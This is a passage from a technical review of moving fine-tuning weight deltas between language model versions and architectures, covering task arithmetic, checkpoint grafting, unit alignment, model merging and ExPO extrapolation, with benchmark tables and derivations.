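Companies and research groups that fine-tune open models usually have a more specialized delta to preserve. Cao and colleagues took the delta from Bio-Medical-Llama, a community model built on Llama 3 8B, and added it to Llama 3.1. The resulting model averages 90% on six medical subject tests, compared with 93% for Bio-Medical-Llama and 77% for Llama 3's general assistant. But it follows instructions much better than Bio-Medical-Llama, scoring 75% on IFEval compared with 52%.

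They also mixed the medical delta with the official Llama 3.1 delta, at half strength each:

θ′₀ + 0.5 Δ(general) + 0.5 Δ(medical).

This raised IFEval to 82% and MATH from 24% to 41%, but lowered the medical average to 84%. Cao and colleagues tried only this weighting, and others would give different trade-offs. For a single delta, they varied the coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5. Performance usually peaked near 1 and changed slowly around it, so 1 is a reasonable default for this pair of models.

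Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with languages. They fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B assistant separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, using about 15,000 examples of each, then added each delta to the Llama 3.1 assistant. The accuracies below are on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model (8B) | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
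| Llama 3 assistant | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 assistant, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 assistant | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 assistant, recycled delta | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

The recycled delta helped in Malagasy and Turkish, where the old fine-tuned model still scored higher than the new assistant. In Sinhala, the new assistant already scored higher than the old fine-tuned model, and the delta made no real difference. Turkish had the largest gain, 15.5 points, but this only brought the new model level with the old fine-tuned one on this test.

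A delta can also include several stages of post-training. Tülu 3 is an open assistant built on Llama 3.1 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took a delta after each stage and backported it to the Llama 3 base. On GSM8K, Tülu 3 scored 76.2, 84.1 and 87.9 after the three stages, and the backported versions scored 71.8, 81.1 and 85.1. The improvement from each stage carried over, though the backported versions scored about three or four points lower than Tülu 3.

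### Which checkpoints accept a delta?

To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training history they knew. Three were saved after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps of the first stage, which used general web text. The other two were saved after 6,000 and 12,000 steps of the second stage, which used higher-quality text with more science and mathematics. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each delta to the other four checkpoints. The table shows GSM8K accuracy.

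| Delta taken from | Added to stage 1, 300K | Stage 1, 600K | Stage 1, 929K | Stage 2, 6K | Stage 2, 12K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, 300K | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, 600K | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Stage 1, 929K | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, 6K | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Stage 2, 12K | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
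| Direct fine-tuning instead | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Grafting between the two second-stage checkpoints works about as well as direct fine-tuning, and slightly better in one direction. Adding an early delta to a late checkpoint makes it much worse. The delta from step 300,000 lowers the final checkpoint's score from 65.5% to 19.6%.

The change in training data seems to matter more than the number of training steps between two checkpoints. The delta from step 300,000 helps the checkpoint at step 929,000, more than 600,000 steps later, but the delta from just 6,000 steps into the second stage slightly harms the same checkpoint. That is a problem for reusing deltas, because a new release may well include a new data mixture.

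Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger base models make better use of a transferred delta, and that transfer works best between models connected by a straight line of good performance through weight space, a property called linear mode connectivity. The experiment can't fully separate these two factors, since the strongest checkpoints are also close together in training. Strength alone is clearly not enough, because early deltas damage the strongest checkpoint most. The team infers connectivity from the scores and leaves the effects of weight movement and changes in the loss landscape to later research. Second-stage deltas may also do so little for earlier checkpoints for the simpler reason that they contain less mathematics to pass on. The second-stage models had learned most of their mathematics before fine-tuning, which added only 10 or 11 points.

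Full post-training deltas behave differently across the same boundary. When the team added the final OLMo 2 assistant's delta to the last first-stage checkpoint, IFEval rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, not far below the assistant's 75.6%. GSM8K rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, compared with 85.3% for the assistant. Instruction following transferred fairly well to a base that lacked the second stage of pretraining, but mathematical skill mostly didn't. The delta didn't help a checkpoint that could barely do any of the tasks, and MMLU accuracy there fell from 25%, the level of guessing, to about 1%.

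### Fine-tuning a grafted model

A poor graft can still be a good place to start training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all twenty grafted OLMo models on the mathematics data, and nineteen outscored the same checkpoint fine-tuned without a graft, by up to 7 points. The two worst grafts on the final checkpoint had fallen to 19.6% and 17.3%, but fine-tuning raised them to 78.6% and 78.7%, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning that checkpoint directly. Training also converged faster from the graft in the runs they plotted.

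The comparison is somewhat biased toward the grafted models. Their deltas came from the same 220,000 examples, so each graft benefits from that data twice, once through the delta and once directly. A fairer baseline would train the ungrafted checkpoint for longer. In practice, though, the old delta already exists and reusing it takes almost no extra compute, so the method can be worthwhile even if extra exposure to the data explains part of the gain. The team also used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check for overfitting. The grafted models did about as well as the others, but most scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test was unlikely to reveal any harm.

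For a developer who releases new bases regularly, they propose repeating the procedure with each release. The developer adds the previous delta to the new base, fine-tunes the model, then subtracts the new base to get the delta for the next release. On the final OLMo checkpoint this reached 78.6%, compared with 77.0% when they recycled only the immediately preceding checkpoint's own delta. The two methods were practically equal on the checkpoint before it, but errors did not build up over the five versions.

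### Moving only the reinforcement learning

Instead of transferring a whole post-training delta, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate the part that reinforcement learning contributes to reasoning. They used two public versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family. One had supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems. The other had training on the same problems with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and rewards those that beat the group's average. They subtracted the first from the second and added the difference to the official Qwen2.5 Instruct model:

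θ_new = θ_Instruct + (θ_GRPO − θ_SFT).

The subtraction isolates the effect of reinforcement learning only if the two models otherwise had the same training. Suppose supervised fine-tuning changes the starting weights θ₀ by S, and reinforcement learning then changes them by a further R. The difference is (θ₀ + S + R) − (θ₀ + S) = R, the change from reinforcement learning alone. Any differences in starting weights or data would also end up in the vector. If the GRPO model instead started directly from θ₀, the difference is R − S, and adding it also subtracts the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Zbeeb and colleagues describe their models both ways, so it isn't clear which vector they tested.

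| Test (accuracy, %) | 1.5B Instruct | With vector | With vector and prompt | 7B Instruct | With vector | With vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard (logic puzzles) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

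The gains that Zbeeb and colleagues emphasise, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K at 1.5B, include the effect of adding "Think step by step" to the prompt. They don't report how the unmodified Instruct model scores with that prompt, so the fairer figure is the 2.6 points gained from the vector alone. The one dramatic gain, on BigBenchHard at 1.5B, starts from a score they call near-random, and the gain at 7B is only about one point. A model that scores near random may be failing to format its answers correctly, and a vector that fixed the formatting would then appear to improve reasoning greatly.

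Each result also comes from a single run. The unmodified 1.5B model scores 45.1% on GSM8K in one table and 45.7% in another, so a difference of about a point means little.

The ablations give somewhat better support. Subtracting the vector from the 1.5B model cut its GSM8K accuracy to 33.4%. With the prompt, adding the vector at half strength gave 47.2%, at full strength 50.0% and at one and a half times full strength 48.1%. A vector from reinforcement learning on programming problems raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1 points, which suggests that some of the effect is general. The vector still gave an advantage when the team added irrelevant numbers to the problems or shuffled their sentences. But almost any large change to a model's weights can lower its accuracy, and Zbeeb and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector of the same size, the control that Ilharco's team used in 2022.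 Their experiment also stays within one release of Qwen2.5, so it shows that a single training stage may transfer between sibling models but doesn't test whether it would transfer to a new base model.

### When the next version has a different architecture

Every successful transfer so far has been between models of the same shape. Lin and colleagues also tried transferring a delta from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, adding it only in layers whose dimensions match. GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.6% to 57.1%, while direct fine-tuning reached 71.2%. Transferring from OLMo 1 to OLMo 2 worked a little better, gaining about 3 points compared with almost 10 from fine-tuning, but transferring from OLMo 2 to OLMo 1 lowered the score.

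Newer model families often change architecture. Qwen3.5 4B has 32 layers where Qwen3 4B has 36, replaces three quarters of the attention layers with a different kind and expands the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. A Qwen3 delta therefore can't be added to most of that network. A delta may not fit even when the new model starts from its predecessor's weights. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with several hundred billion weights that was initialized this way but expanded from 128 experts to 320, so a delta from the previous generation would have no entries for the additional experts.

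Recent results are mixed for models that keep the same shape. The Qwen3-4B deltas in *Thinking at the Right Size* transferred well, but *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results with the same family. It studies small personal adapters on phones, which store a compact weight change learned from one user's history. Copying an adapter to an updated model therefore transfers a weight difference on a small scale.

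In one experiment, adapters trained to predict how each of 19 users would tag a film were copied from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version with the same architecture and vocabulary. Accuracy was 7.2 points lower than with the same adapters on the old model, and it fell for 18 of the 19 users. Copying the adapters also changed 23% of the answers that had been right before. Benchmark averages like Lin's and Cao's don't reveal such changes, which matter to anyone who needs a model's answers to stay the same. An adapter trained on fewer than 200 films may be more fragile than a full post-training delta, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the Llama experiments.

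Chen and colleagues transfer the old model's outputs instead. The phone records the probabilities that the old personal model gives to each tag, unloads that model and trains a new adapter to reproduce those probabilities. This works between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 despite the new layers and vocabulary. It kept the old accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's own labels. It does require training, which took 38 minutes and a fifth of the battery on one phone for the 4B model.

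## Why does adding weight differences work at all, and when do two models not fit?

Whether a delta is useful in a second model depends on how that model's output responds to changes in its weights. For small changes, a linear approximation captures most of this response.

### The linear account

Let f(x; θ) be one output of a network, such as the score it gives to a particular next token after the text x. The gradient ∇f lists how fast that output changes as each weight changes. Near the starting weights θ₀,

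f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ.

The dot product multiplies each weight's change by the rate at which the output changes with that weight, then adds up the results. Adding Δ to a target model with weights θ′ changes its output by about ∇f(x; θ′) · Δ, so Δ has roughly the same effect on the donor's base and the target if their gradients have the same dot product with Δ. This can be true even when the two models give quite different scores, as when the target has learned Chinese and the donor's base has not.

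The next term of the approximation shows how this agreement breaks down. Write the target as θ′ = θ₀ + D, where D is whatever separates it from the donor's base, such as further pretraining. The delta's effect on the target then differs from its effect on the donor by about

Dᵀ H Δ,

where H holds the second derivatives, which say how each weight's gradient changes as the other weights move. The mismatch grows with the distance between the bases, the size of the delta and the curvature of the function. It vanishes if D and Δ change weights that don't interact.

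This fits the OLMo 2 results, in which deltas worked between neighbouring checkpoints but did harm across a change in training data. But the formula doesn't give the size of D at which a graft fails, and it leaves out higher-order terms that matter when the movements are large.

### How much of task arithmetic is linear?

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* measured this on three sizes of CLIP's image network. The team fine-tuned each network separately on each of eight classification tasks, then added all eight task vectors, once to the ordinary network and once to its linear approximation around θ₀, with the coefficient tuned separately for each. The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks.

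| Version | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any addition | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Vectors added to the linear approximation | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Vectors added to the ordinary network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Linear approximation fine-tuned, its own vectors added | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

For the smallest network, addition gained 23 points in the ordinary version and about 9 in the linear one. The linear terms account for at most about half of the gain, but linearity helps keep tasks from interfering with each other. After all eight additions, that network's linear version kept 82% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 77% for the ordinary version. The best results came from fine-tuning the linear approximation directly, which produces different vectors.

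The paper's explanation is weight disentanglement. A model has this property for a set of task vectors if its output splits into a sum,

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; λ₁τ₁) + g₂(x; λ₂τ₂) + …,

where each g with a task number is zero for inputs outside that task, and g₀ is zero for inputs inside any of them. Each vector then changes the model's answers on its own task and nowhere else. The individual g's can be as nonlinear as they like.

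The team measured departures from this ideal by counting, for pairs of tasks, how often a model with both vectors answered differently from a model with only the relevant one. Disagreement was low near the pretrained weights and rose when both coefficients exceeded one. The property seems to come from pretraining. When the team fine-tuned randomly initialised networks, the smallest reached 48.5% on single tasks, but adding its eight vectors gave 5.5%, about what it scored before any training.

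Weight disentanglement only partly applies to chat vectors. The definition assumes that the tasks have separate inputs, such as satellite photographs and traffic signs, but a chat vector and a language delta both act on the same Chinese question. The experiments also add several deltas to one base, and the property doesn't directly cover moving a delta to a different base.

Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, note that linear fine-tuning also doubles the compute needed to train and run a model and limits what the model can learn. They instead train an ordinary network to match the internal activations of a linear one, both with the linear teacher's full task vector applied and with only fractions of it applied. The ordinary network outperformed its teacher in tests on CLIP and the text model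 T5. They conclude that task arithmetic needs update directions that are localised and approximately linear, but not a strictly linear model. The method must be used during fine-tuning, so it can't improve a delta computed from an assistant that has already been released.

### Identical functions, different weights

Two models that behave identically can have completely different gradients. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, outputs a·b·x, with the input fixed at x = 1. Every base in this table outputs 0, and each receives the same delta, Δ = (0.2, 0.4).

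| Base (a, b) | Gradient | Linear prediction of the change | Weights after adding Δ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +0.40 | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.48 |
| (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −0.40 | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.32 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | +0.80 | (2.2, 0.4) | 0.88 |

The first two bases compute the same function for every x, but the delta has opposite effects on them. On the third, it has nearly twice its original effect. The mismatch formula gives the exact gap between the first two outputs because this function has no higher-order terms. The bases differ by D = (−2, 0), and the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one in a and b, which equals 1, so the gap is −2 × 0.4 = −0.80.

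The fix is to apply to the delta the transformation that turns the first base into the second. Here that means flipping both signs (zero stays zero). Adding the flipped delta to the second base gives (−1.2, −0.4), which outputs 0.48 as intended.

Many different sets of weights can give a large network the same output. A hidden unit is one number computed inside a layer, with a row of incoming weights and a column of outgoing ones. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights and biases, leaves the network's output unchanged. In matrix form, if the permutation matrix P reorders the units, the layer's weights W₁ and biases b₁ become PW₁ and Pb₁, and the next layer's weights W₂ become W₂Pᵀ, which undoes the reordering. Ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orderings. Rescaling can also leave the output unchanged in networks that use ReLU, a common activation function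 that replaces negative values with zero. In these networks, a unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by any positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number.

Similar benchmark scores are poor evidence that the same delta will work on two base models. If training gave unit 17 in one model the same role as unit 503 in the other, adding a delta from one directly to the other changes the wrong unit.

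### Why a shared history usually helps

If two networks are trained from different random starting points, units in the same position can't be expected to play the same role. In copies of one pretrained model, those units start with the same role, and fine-tuning is usually too short to change the roles much.

A common way to check this is to test for linear mode connectivity, by seeing whether the model with weights

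(1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

performs well for every t between 0 and 1. The two-weight network shows how this can fail. The tuned models (1.2, 0.4) and (−1.2, −0.4) both output 0.48, but their midpoint is (0, 0), which outputs 0.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that variants that share a training trajectory can usually be interpolated with negligible loss, while models from different bases need their units aligned first. Adding weight differences from Llama 3 directly to Llama 3.1 works, so the two bases' units probably still line up. That would be surprising if Meta had trained Llama 3.1 from a random start.

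Connectivity doesn't guarantee a good graft. Suppose one model is θ₀ + D after language training and another is θ₀ + Δ after chat training. The midpoint between them is θ₀ + ½(D + Δ), while the graft is θ₀ + D + Δ, twice as far from the original base in the same direction. Even if every point on the line between the two models performs well, the graft may not. Shared ancestry isn't enough either, since the early OLMo 2 deltas damaged later checkpoints of the same training run.

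### Lining up units before the transfer

If two bases differ mainly in the order of their units, reordering the delta should make it fit. Re-basin methods use this idea to move one model into the other's region of low loss. Researchers conjectured in 2022 that independently trained networks become linearly connected once their units are in matching order. Git Re-Basin, from 2023, searches for such an order, but its early successes were only on networks simpler than transformers.

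*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani et al., 2025) extends the approach to transformers with a method called TransFusion. It needs only the weights of the two base models and the delta, with no training or data.

1. **Match the attention heads.** An attention layer consists of several heads, parallel parts that each gather information from other positions in the input. Mixing units from different heads would change the function, so TransFusion first pairs whole heads. It compares them by the singular values of their weight matrices, which don't depend on the order of the units, and picks the pairing with the smallest total distance.
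2. **Match the units inside each pair of heads.** It chooses the order that makes the weights of the two heads most similar, measured by their dot product. It also reorders the feed-forward layers by dot product, one layer at a time, and repeats the whole process until the orders settle.
3. **Keep the shortcuts consistent.** Transformers add each block's input to its output. If the two parts have different orders, the sum mixes unrelated units, so TransFusion reorders the shortcut to match.

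It then adds the reordered delta to the new base. Rinaldi and colleagues proved that reordering attention this way does not change the function it computes.

The experiments used two versions of CLIP ViT-B/16 with identical architectures but different pretraining data. The text tasks used CLIP's text network and kept the classifier trained for the old model. The table gives the change in accuracy on the image tasks at λ = 1, in percentage points.

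| Task | New base | Plain addition | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 49.02% | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| DTD (textures) | 47.50% | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.42% | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 45.97% | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 55.00% | −8.29 | +3.58 | +6.50 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.69% | +0.23 | +5.73 | +5.96 |
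| RTE (inference) | 54.51% | −2.53 | +2.17 | +3.61 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 40.94% | −0.77 | +1.44 | +2.49 |

Alignment clearly prevents damage but transfers little of the skill. Plain addition of the satellite vector also lowered accuracy on a separate set of ImageNet pictures by 16 points, while the aligned vector lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. On satellite photographs, the old model scored well above 95% after fine-tuning, but the new base with the aligned vector reached only 54%. Using ten labelled examples per class to set a coefficient for each layer raised the gain to 10 points on satellite photographs and 10.5 on house numbers.

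Two later papers retested TransFusion on eight tasks with another pair of CLIP models and found average gains of only 1.1 and 1.6 points. Evidently, either the order of units isn't the main difference between separately pretrained models, or TransFusion doesn't find the right order. Rinaldi and colleagues suggest matching units by how they respond to data, as the later methods do.

The method's value for large language models is still unknown. The 2025 experiments used small encoders for classification, and none tested whether a chat model can still hold a conversation after realignment. The proof covers only attention in which every head has its own query, key and value matrices. In Llama 3, groups of heads share key and value matrices, so heads can't be reordered independently and the matching step would need changes.

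### Models of different sizes

Plain addition isn't defined between models of different widths. Llama 2 7B passes 4,096 numbers from one layer to the next and Llama 2 13B passes 5,120, so a 4,096 × 4,096 block of changes from the first can't be added to a 5,120 × 5,120 block of weights in the second. The larger model also has 40 layers to the smaller one's 32, so eight layers would have no delta. Padding the smaller matrices with zeros makes the sum possible, but there is no reason for the first 4,096 units of the larger model to correspond to the units of the smaller one.

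Two papers from 2026 translate the delta instead. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, introduced a method called THESEUS. It runs the same examples through both bases and records the numbers entering and leaving each layer. It then finds the rotation that brings one model's numbers closest to the other's, a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. With R_in for the rotation on the input side and R_out for the one on the output side, the translated delta for a layer is

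Δ_B = R_outᵀ Δ_A R_in.

The rotations fit the delta to the new layer's dimensions. When the target is wider, they also preserve the delta's overall magnitude.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, changed what the output rotation matches. Under plain gradient descent, each training step changes a layer's weights by −η g xᵀ, where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. A delta is the sum of these products:

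Δ = −(η₁g₁x₁ᵀ + η₂g₂x₂ᵀ + …).

BiCo therefore aligns inputs with inputs and output gradients with output gradients. It estimates both rotations from one pass through the two base models, because the gradients from the original fine-tuning are no longer available. Computing a gradient requires a loss, so BiCo needs some examples of the task.

The table shows Son and colleagues' results for both methods. The T5 row gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the text network's output, and the other rows are averages over eight image tasks.

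| Transfer | Target before | Plain or zero-padded addition | THESEUS | BiCo | Target fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, same architecture, 5 examples per class | 62.2 | 54.2 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| CLIP, narrow to wide, 100 examples | 57.7 | 53.8 | 61.5 | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| CLIP, to a wider and deeper model, 100 examples | 73.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, 200 examples | 71.1 | – | 74.8 | 76.1 | 86.8 |

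To handle the extra layers in the wider and deeper model, BiCo matches each target layer to the source layer at about the same relative depth and uses some source layers more than once. The paper reports a starting average of 70.29 and a gain of 12.89 points for this model, but the eight individual starting scores average 72.96, which makes the gain about 10.2.

Aligning both the inputs and the output gradients worked better than aligning either alone. In the same-architecture test with 100 examples, aligning both gave 79.7%, aligning only the output gradients gave 70.5%, and aligning only the inputs gave 61.2%, slightly below the untouched target.

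THESEUS did better in its own paper, gaining 10.7 points from narrow to wide with 1,600 examples. Even with 32 examples it gained 5.8 points, more than the 3.8 that Son and colleagues found with 100. The most likely reason is that Rinaldi and colleagues searched for the coefficient that gave the best result, while Son and colleagues left it at 1. This difference probably also explains why plain addition between the same two CLIP pretraining sets looked harmless in one paper (+0.3 points) and damaging in the other (−8.0), since a search can end at a coefficient near zero, where the addition changes little.

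A control in the THESEUS paper shows that the delta's content matters, since a random update passed through the same rotations gained at most 0.4 points. Translating the delta seems most useful when labelled data are scarce. On T5, the translated delta raised accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9% when the classifier had 640 training examples, but only from 81.9% to 85.8% with 3,200.

In the experiment closest to assistant behaviour, Rinaldi and colleagues moved a summarisation delta from Flan-T5 to T5-v1.1 and improved a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries by 36.5% relative to the untouched target. Neither paper's main experiments transfer a full post-training delta between chat models of different sizes, so they don't show whether a 7B assistant's conversational behaviour could be transferred to a 70B base.

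### When deltas interfere with one another

Several deltas can interfere with one another even when they share a base. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes. Standard tests don't reveal them because they use source models that were all trained with the same recipe.

One is unequal magnitude, which can result from different learning rates or training lengths. If two perpendicular task vectors have magnitudes in the ratio r = ‖τ₁‖/‖τ₂‖, the cosine between their sum and the shorter vector τ₁ is

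r / √(1 + r²).

At r = 0.1 this is about 0.1, so the sum points in almost the same direction as the longer vector. In vision tests, unequal magnitudes cut the merged model's accuracy by up to 41.3% relative to the separate models.

The cosine alone doesn't explain the loss, though, because in the linear account, adding a long vector leaves the short vector's contribution intact. More plausibly, the long vector has side effects on the other task, or a coefficient low enough to limit those effects makes the short vector too weak.

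The other cause is low confidence. Some training techniques are designed to stop a classifier from assigning probabilities close to one, and merging models trained this way cut accuracy by up to 53.3%. Yoshida and colleagues recommend merging overconfident models and correcting their confidence afterwards.

DisTaC prepares each model before merging. It rescales the task vector, then briefly trains the rescaled model to reproduce the original's outputs on unlabelled data. This training recovered accuracy within about 100 steps. The team found that shrinking the longer vector was much safer than stretching the shorter one. Stretching a vector to three times its length left the model worse than before fine-tuning. They tested image and text classification and left generative language models for later research.

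*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) merged specialised versions of Google's large language model PaLM 2, ranging from 1 to 64 billion weights. Larger models were consistently easier to merge, and merging worked better when the base model was instruction-tuned. The effect of size agrees with the CLIP results, in which larger networks showed more weight disentanglement.

Hitit and colleagues tested a less orderly mixture of models. For each of four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B), they collected twelve public fine-tuned versions with varied and sometimes conflicting purposes, merged random subsets of them, and ran the merged models on sixteen benchmarks. The table shows the average change from the base model in percentage points.

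| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES (drops small changes and those with conflicting signs) | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock (moves part of the way to the average model) | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge (keeps each delta's main directions and separates them) | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
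| Iso-C (gives all directions of the sum equal strength) | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting (strengthens weak directions) | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |

Hitit and colleagues conclude that only plain task arithmetic, the oldest method, reliably improves the models. Every merge of six or more models they tried with it beat the base. TIES with Subspace Boosting also beat the base in at least 97% of merges of that size, but by less than 0.4 points on average, so their conclusion holds only for noticeable gains. The two methods with the largest losses moved the weights much farther from the base than task arithmetic did, often several times as far. Hitit and colleagues suspect that this takes the model out of the region where linear combinations work.

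The gains are still small. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned versions beat their base, so merges were often compared with weak models. With Llama 3.1 8B, where one fine-tuned version was unusually strong, 13% of the two-model merges beat it and none of the larger merges did. With two models, task arithmetic beat the base only about half the time. The paper is also unclear about how much weight each delta gets. Its formula adds the deltas at full strength, but its discussion describes an average, which for twelve models would scale each delta to a twelfth.

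The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and the team ran them without chat formatting. A chat vector that greatly improved conversation might barely raise the scores, so the one-point gains don't contradict the much larger improvements in instruction following that grafting produced.

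## Does moving past an aligned checkpoint improve it, and when does it stop helping?

Extrapolation avoids the problem of mismatched models because it adds a delta to the model it came from. Training makes θ₁ better than θ₀, but the model may not keep improving further along the same line. Zheng and colleagues argued in 2024 that it usually does when θ₀ is a supervised checkpoint and θ₁ is the same model after preference training. They published a revised version of their method, ExPO, at the ACL conference in July 2025.

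### The argument for going further

Let ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. Nobody can write ω down as a formula, but a reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts can stand in for it. If the delta Δ = θ₁ − θ₀ is small, a first-order expansion around the supervised checkpoint gives

ω(θ₀ + γΔ) ≈ ω(θ₀) + γ ∇ω(θ₀) · Δ.

At γ = 1 the left side is ω(θ₁), so the dot product is about ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀), which is positive if preference training worked. On this approximation, performance rises in a straight line as γ goes from 0 to 1. ExPO continues past 1. Writing γ as 1 + α gives

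ω(θ₁ + αΔ) ≈ ω(θ₁) + α(ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀)).

With α = 0.5, for example, the model should gain half as much again as it gained from preference training, without any further training.

The argument depends on Δ being small, which it is for zephyr-7b-dpo. DPO moved the weights about 1/28 as far as supervised fine-tuning did (0.0357 against 0.9882). Zheng and colleagues also measured a distance of 0.9889 from the base model straight to the DPO model. If both stages had moved the weights in the same direction, that distance would have been 1.024, so DPO must have moved them nearly perpendicular to the supervised fine-tuning change rather than further along it.

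They also tested models between the two checkpoints. For several open models trained with DPO or RLHF, they interpolated the weights with γ between 0 and 1 and scored the answers with two reward models. The interpolated models wrote fluent text, and their scores fell between those of the two endpoints and rose with γ.

### Stopping preference training early

The main experiment tests whether extrapolation can replace some of the training. The full Zephyr recipe runs DPO for 478 steps on 61,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked. Zheng and colleagues trained new models from the same supervised checkpoint for 10%, 20% and 40% of those steps, then extrapolated these models and the fully trained one.

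To choose α, they built an extrapolated model for each candidate value, had it answer 1,000 prompts outside the training set, and kept the value with the highest average score from an external reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They then tested the chosen model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the model's answer to each of 805 instructions is better than GPT-4's. The judge tends to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate.

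| Share of DPO steps | Best α | Length-controlled win rate | With ExPO | Raw win rate | With ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.6% | 22.7% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The supervised checkpoint has a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%. A model trained for a fifth of the DPO steps and then extrapolated beats the fully trained one by four points. Full training took about 12 GPU-hours, while the shorter run took 2.5 and the search for α another 0.5, which is 75% less in total. The search also runs on much cheaper hardware, needing one 24 GB graphics card for a 7B model and two 80 GB cards for a 70B model.

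The saving depends on stopping training at the right point, though. With length control, the models extrapolated from 10% and 40% of the steps both score slightly below the fully trained model. The reward on the 1,000 prompts also peaks at 20%, so a team could use it to find the best stopping point. However, they would have to train and search at several stopping points, which would use up some of the saving.

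An α of 8 is less extreme than it looks because it multiplies a very short delta. If every training step moved the weights the same distance in the same direction, the four extrapolated models would lie at 90%, 70%, 60% and 130% of the full run's distance from the supervised checkpoint. Real training steps vary in size and direction, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that extrapolating an early checkpoint mostly skips ahead in training, whereas extrapolating the finished model moves it past the point where the full run would have ended.

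### Where the straight line bends

The first-order formula's predictions can be checked against the results. The supervised checkpoint averages a reward of 3.42 on the AlpacaEval instructions. Adding α times the gain from DPO to each model's own reward gives the predictions in this table.

| Share of DPO steps | Reward before ExPO | Straight-line prediction | Reward with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.97 | 8.37 | 6.57 |
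| 20% | 4.70 | 7.90 | 6.95 |
| 40% | 5.77 | 6.95 | 6.75 |
| 100% | 6.16 | 6.98 | 6.52 |

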